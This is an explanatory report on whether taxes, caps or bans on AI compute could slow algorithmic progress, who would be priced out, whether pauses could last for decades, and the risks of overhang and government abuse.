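Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute the original researchers used for each of 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100 chips per project would have allowed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a model, though some of these needed many chips for a short test. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches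 a similar conclusion, citing DeepSeek-V3 as a near-frontier model built with restricted hardware.

Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. The computation used by published projects has also been growing about 2.5-fold each year, so a cap that would have allowed half of past innovations might allow far fewer future ones.

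*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. The researchers trained small models with older and newer methods and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same accuracy. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computation than its predecessor at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher one. When they extended these trends to the largest models of 2023, two changes whose benefits grow with scale accounted for 88% of the improvement (measured on a logarithmic scale): the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

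If most of the gain from a new method appears only in large models, developers who can't afford large models will miss it. But the experiments used tiny models, and applying their results to the largest models of 2023 meant extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that AI improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

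Another approach is to ask whether AI companies can replace compute with researchers. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) collected data on wages, staff and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company cuts its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to wages.

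Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that if the price of compute doubled relative to that of researchers, companies would cut compute per researcher by about five-sixths. Their second model assumed that experiments have to grow along with frontier models to be useful. It gave an elasticity of about zero, so extra researchers could not make up for missing experiments. The data are too limited to show which model is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training.

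Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that experiments are the only thing limiting new methods and worked out what would follow. They measured AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task (in the time it takes a person) that AI completes half the time. In their model,

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

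Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β is the eventual percentage improvement in methods from 1% more compute for experiments. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

Part of this was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models within each family were built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as predicted, but leveled off slightly in the largest models.

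Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, to project AI progress. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than if the old trend continued. The dates depend on a trend measured up to 2025, so the delays are more informative than the dates. They are also much longer than a one-time price increase would cause, because slower growth puts developers further behind every year.

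The two extreme assumptions about methods give rough limits on how far a one-time cost increase would set back the frontier. If methods improve threefold a year whatever compute costs, a developer's computation multiplied by the efficiency of its methods grows about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3), so a tenfold price rise sets the developer back one year. If progress in methods depends entirely on compute, methods are delayed as much as hardware, and the setback is the full 1.9 years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts something in between, because more investment in algorithms would partly make up for scarcer compute.

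Developers could also postpone the effect. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* estimates that they could keep increasing the size of training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other work. If that work includes experiments, they would have fewer new methods to use later.

AI research done by AI could eventually weaken the link between compute and progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for AI to keep speeding up its own improvement with no growth in computing power. They find that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI's ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9%, though it has been increasing. If it passed 15%, slower growth in compute would no longer be enough to keep progress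 from accelerating.

### Who would be priced out first

The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026. Buying the same capacity would take another $200 billion a year if costs rose 25%, and another $800 billion if costs doubled. If costs rose tenfold, the companies would need another $7.2 trillion a year, which they could not raise.

Leading AI companies could probably absorb a cost increase of 25% to 50%, since they kept expanding when chip rents rose in 2026. However, growing demand and older fixed-price contracts made that easier. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2023. At that rate, its budget doubles in six months, which is enough to make up for a doubling in the cost of compute. The budget can't keep growing this fast for many more years, so the same cost increase would restrict the company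 more later than now.

Smaller developers could absorb less of a cost increase. Anthropic spends $50 million on compute in about half a day. A model large enough for California's safety law to apply takes about $38 million of rented compute, so a startup with $50 million to spend could afford one today but not if compute prices doubled.

A university group with $1 million a year can rent about 42 H100s around the clock. It could rent 21 if the price doubled and only 4 if it rose tenfold. Eight would have been enough for half of the innovations in Peter Barnett's study.

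Small developers might also take longer to recover. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that training methods improve 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. At these rates, and with hardware improving 49% a year, a tenfold price rise would set a large developer back 1.8 years and a small one 2.9 years.

People who only use existing models would be less affected, because the cost of using them falls so quickly. If compute costs doubled and the provider passed on the whole increase, a school or hospital in a poor country would be delayed by about five months. A local company that wanted to train its own model would face the same obstacles as any other startup, often with less money.

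A government could exempt small buyers, but large buyers could exploit any exemption. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. That would preserve small buyers' access to compute and make chips easier to track, but it would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign-owned data centers.

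### Whether limits could last for decades

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, thinks ordinary regulation could hold AI back for a long time. His main example is the long halt in American nuclear construction, during which democracy and economic growth continued. He also cites research on cooling the climate artificially, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and the genetic modification of people. Most of the pauses he has found lasted about 50 years.

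Heninger doesn't expect research to simply move abroad. Innovation tends to happen in a few cities with the right combination of skills, money and laws, which is hard to recreate elsewhere. AI also depends on a handful of suppliers and on large, expensive data centers. He expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause because money and talent would go to other industries.

Matthew Barnett argues that an indefinite halt would probably require a worldwide police state. He calculates that even if a ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress might bring it back down within a decade, assuming the cost of computation halves every two to three years. At Epoch AI's faster rate, that would take six years. Any country that ignored the ban could become enormously rich, and he notes that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens even though the rewards are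 much smaller.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose doubts that governments would ever impose a truly international pause. If only some countries paused, developers there could work remotely on computers elsewhere, and the researchers least concerned about safety would be the most likely to leave. Belrose also expects enforcement to become harder each year as hardware gets smaller and cheaper.

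Part of this disagreement is about what counts as "lasting". Heninger's evidence covers decades, and he understands Barnett to accept that a regulatory ratchet might hold AI back for 50 years. In 2023, Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He pointed out that Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. His argument is strongest against a halt meant to last for centuries.

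For a halt of a few decades, the main uncertainty is how quickly the number of chips developers need would fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that would have taken 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 but only about 1,000 two years later. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a single H100 could do the same work a little over eight years after 2022. At that pace, a system that tracks only large data centers would not last 50 years. Such a system could last much longer if Heninger is right that research would slow, but the innovations that needed only eight chips suggest that some progress would continue.

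The technologies in Heninger's examples were also easier to stop than AI would be. Few people had ever used those technologies, and electricity customers could use coal instead of nuclear power. AI already has hundreds of millions of users. And American rules did not stop nuclear construction in China or South Korea.

Peter Barnett wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI, but he accepts much of the practical objection. His plan would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and track every new chip. He thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research if the halt lasted more than a few months, perhaps by interviewing researchers regularly. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's nuclear sites, as a precedent for intrusive inspections between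 rivals. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Raising the cost of compute requires less enforcement than a ban. A single violation could defeat a ban on dangerous models, but a tax can still raise most buyers' costs when a few avoid it. *Deconfusing Pauses* makes a similar distinction, arguing that countries can slow AI through economic and regulatory measures without an international consensus. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* likewise expresses more hope for domestic regulation than for international restraint, though not much for either.

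### The danger of controlling compute

Some critics think the power to control compute could be worse than the risks it is meant to prevent. One, who advised the US government on AI chip export controls, objects to comparing chips with uranium. Officials can make sure uranium goes only to power plants without monitoring how people use the electricity. AI chips, however, have many legitimate uses. After months of looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses without invading everyone's privacy, this critic concluded that there probably isn't one. A government that was already becoming less democratic could use such controls to stay in power permanently.

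Supporters of a pause reply that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that large data centers are no harder to control today. That argument weakens as a dangerous model needs fewer chips. Peter Barnett hopes that monitoring could distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing much else, but he says the technology must advance beyond prototypes before it could withstand a determined government.

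The risk that officials will abuse their control over compute depends on the policy. A tax at one published rate gives them little say over who may use compute. A production cap gives more power to whoever distributes the permits, though auctioning the permits would limit that power. A licensing system in which officials approve each large project gives them the most power, because they could refuse a political opponent's project and call the refusal a safety decision.

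### How an increase could end

| Cause | What happens | What would slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Buyers smuggle chips or hide what they do with them | Tracking chips from the factory |
| Substitution | Developers find methods or products that the rule doesn't cover | Broader rules, or limits on research |
| Relocation | Companies build data centers in other countries | Shared rules or export controls |
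| Repeal | A government removes the rule | A treaty, or voters who want to keep it |

Substitution is probably the hardest of these to reverse. Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and rates how easily governments could undo each one. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to undo, since researchers won't forget a published method. Governments would find it difficult to recover untracked chips, but easier to reverse the effects of corporate lobbying. Relocation falls in between, because a company can move its next project back but may leave a data center behind.

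Repeal can happen fastest, and its effect depends on how the policy raised costs. When a government removes a tax on compute, the price immediately falls to the level that hardware progress has made possible. Suppose a tax doubled the price of compute for five years. Computation that originally cost $100 would cost $27 just before the repeal and $14 just after it, so the same budget would buy twice as much. If the tax had instead risen every year to hold the price at $100, repeal would cut the price from $100 to $14.

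Opponents of a pause call this stored-up progress an overhang. *Pause For Thought* explains that hardware and methods would keep improving while developers waited. Belrose calculates that chips would give 16 times as much performance for the money after a ten-year pause in software, if their price-performance doubled every 2.5 years. At Epoch AI's current rate, they would give 54 times as much. Belrose fears that AI would improve too suddenly after the pause for researchers to find and correct dangerous behavior, and that the extra time for safety work would have been wasted.

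A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* objects that this would happen only if governments removed every limit at once, which nobody proposes. Belrose doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule, and adds that even if they did, the hardware available for training would improve faster than without a pause. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that there is little or no overhang today, because developers already use new ideas about as soon as the hardware allows. A long restriction could create an overhang.

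If a tax had cut chip orders for years, chipmakers would also have built fewer factories, and a rush of buyers after the repeal would push prices up until new ones opened. A policy that had driven out suppliers and skilled workers would leave the industry even less able to expand quickly, as Vogtle's builders found. The policies whose effects last longest after repeal are therefore the least likely to cause a sudden jump, but they do the most damage to everyone else who needs chips.
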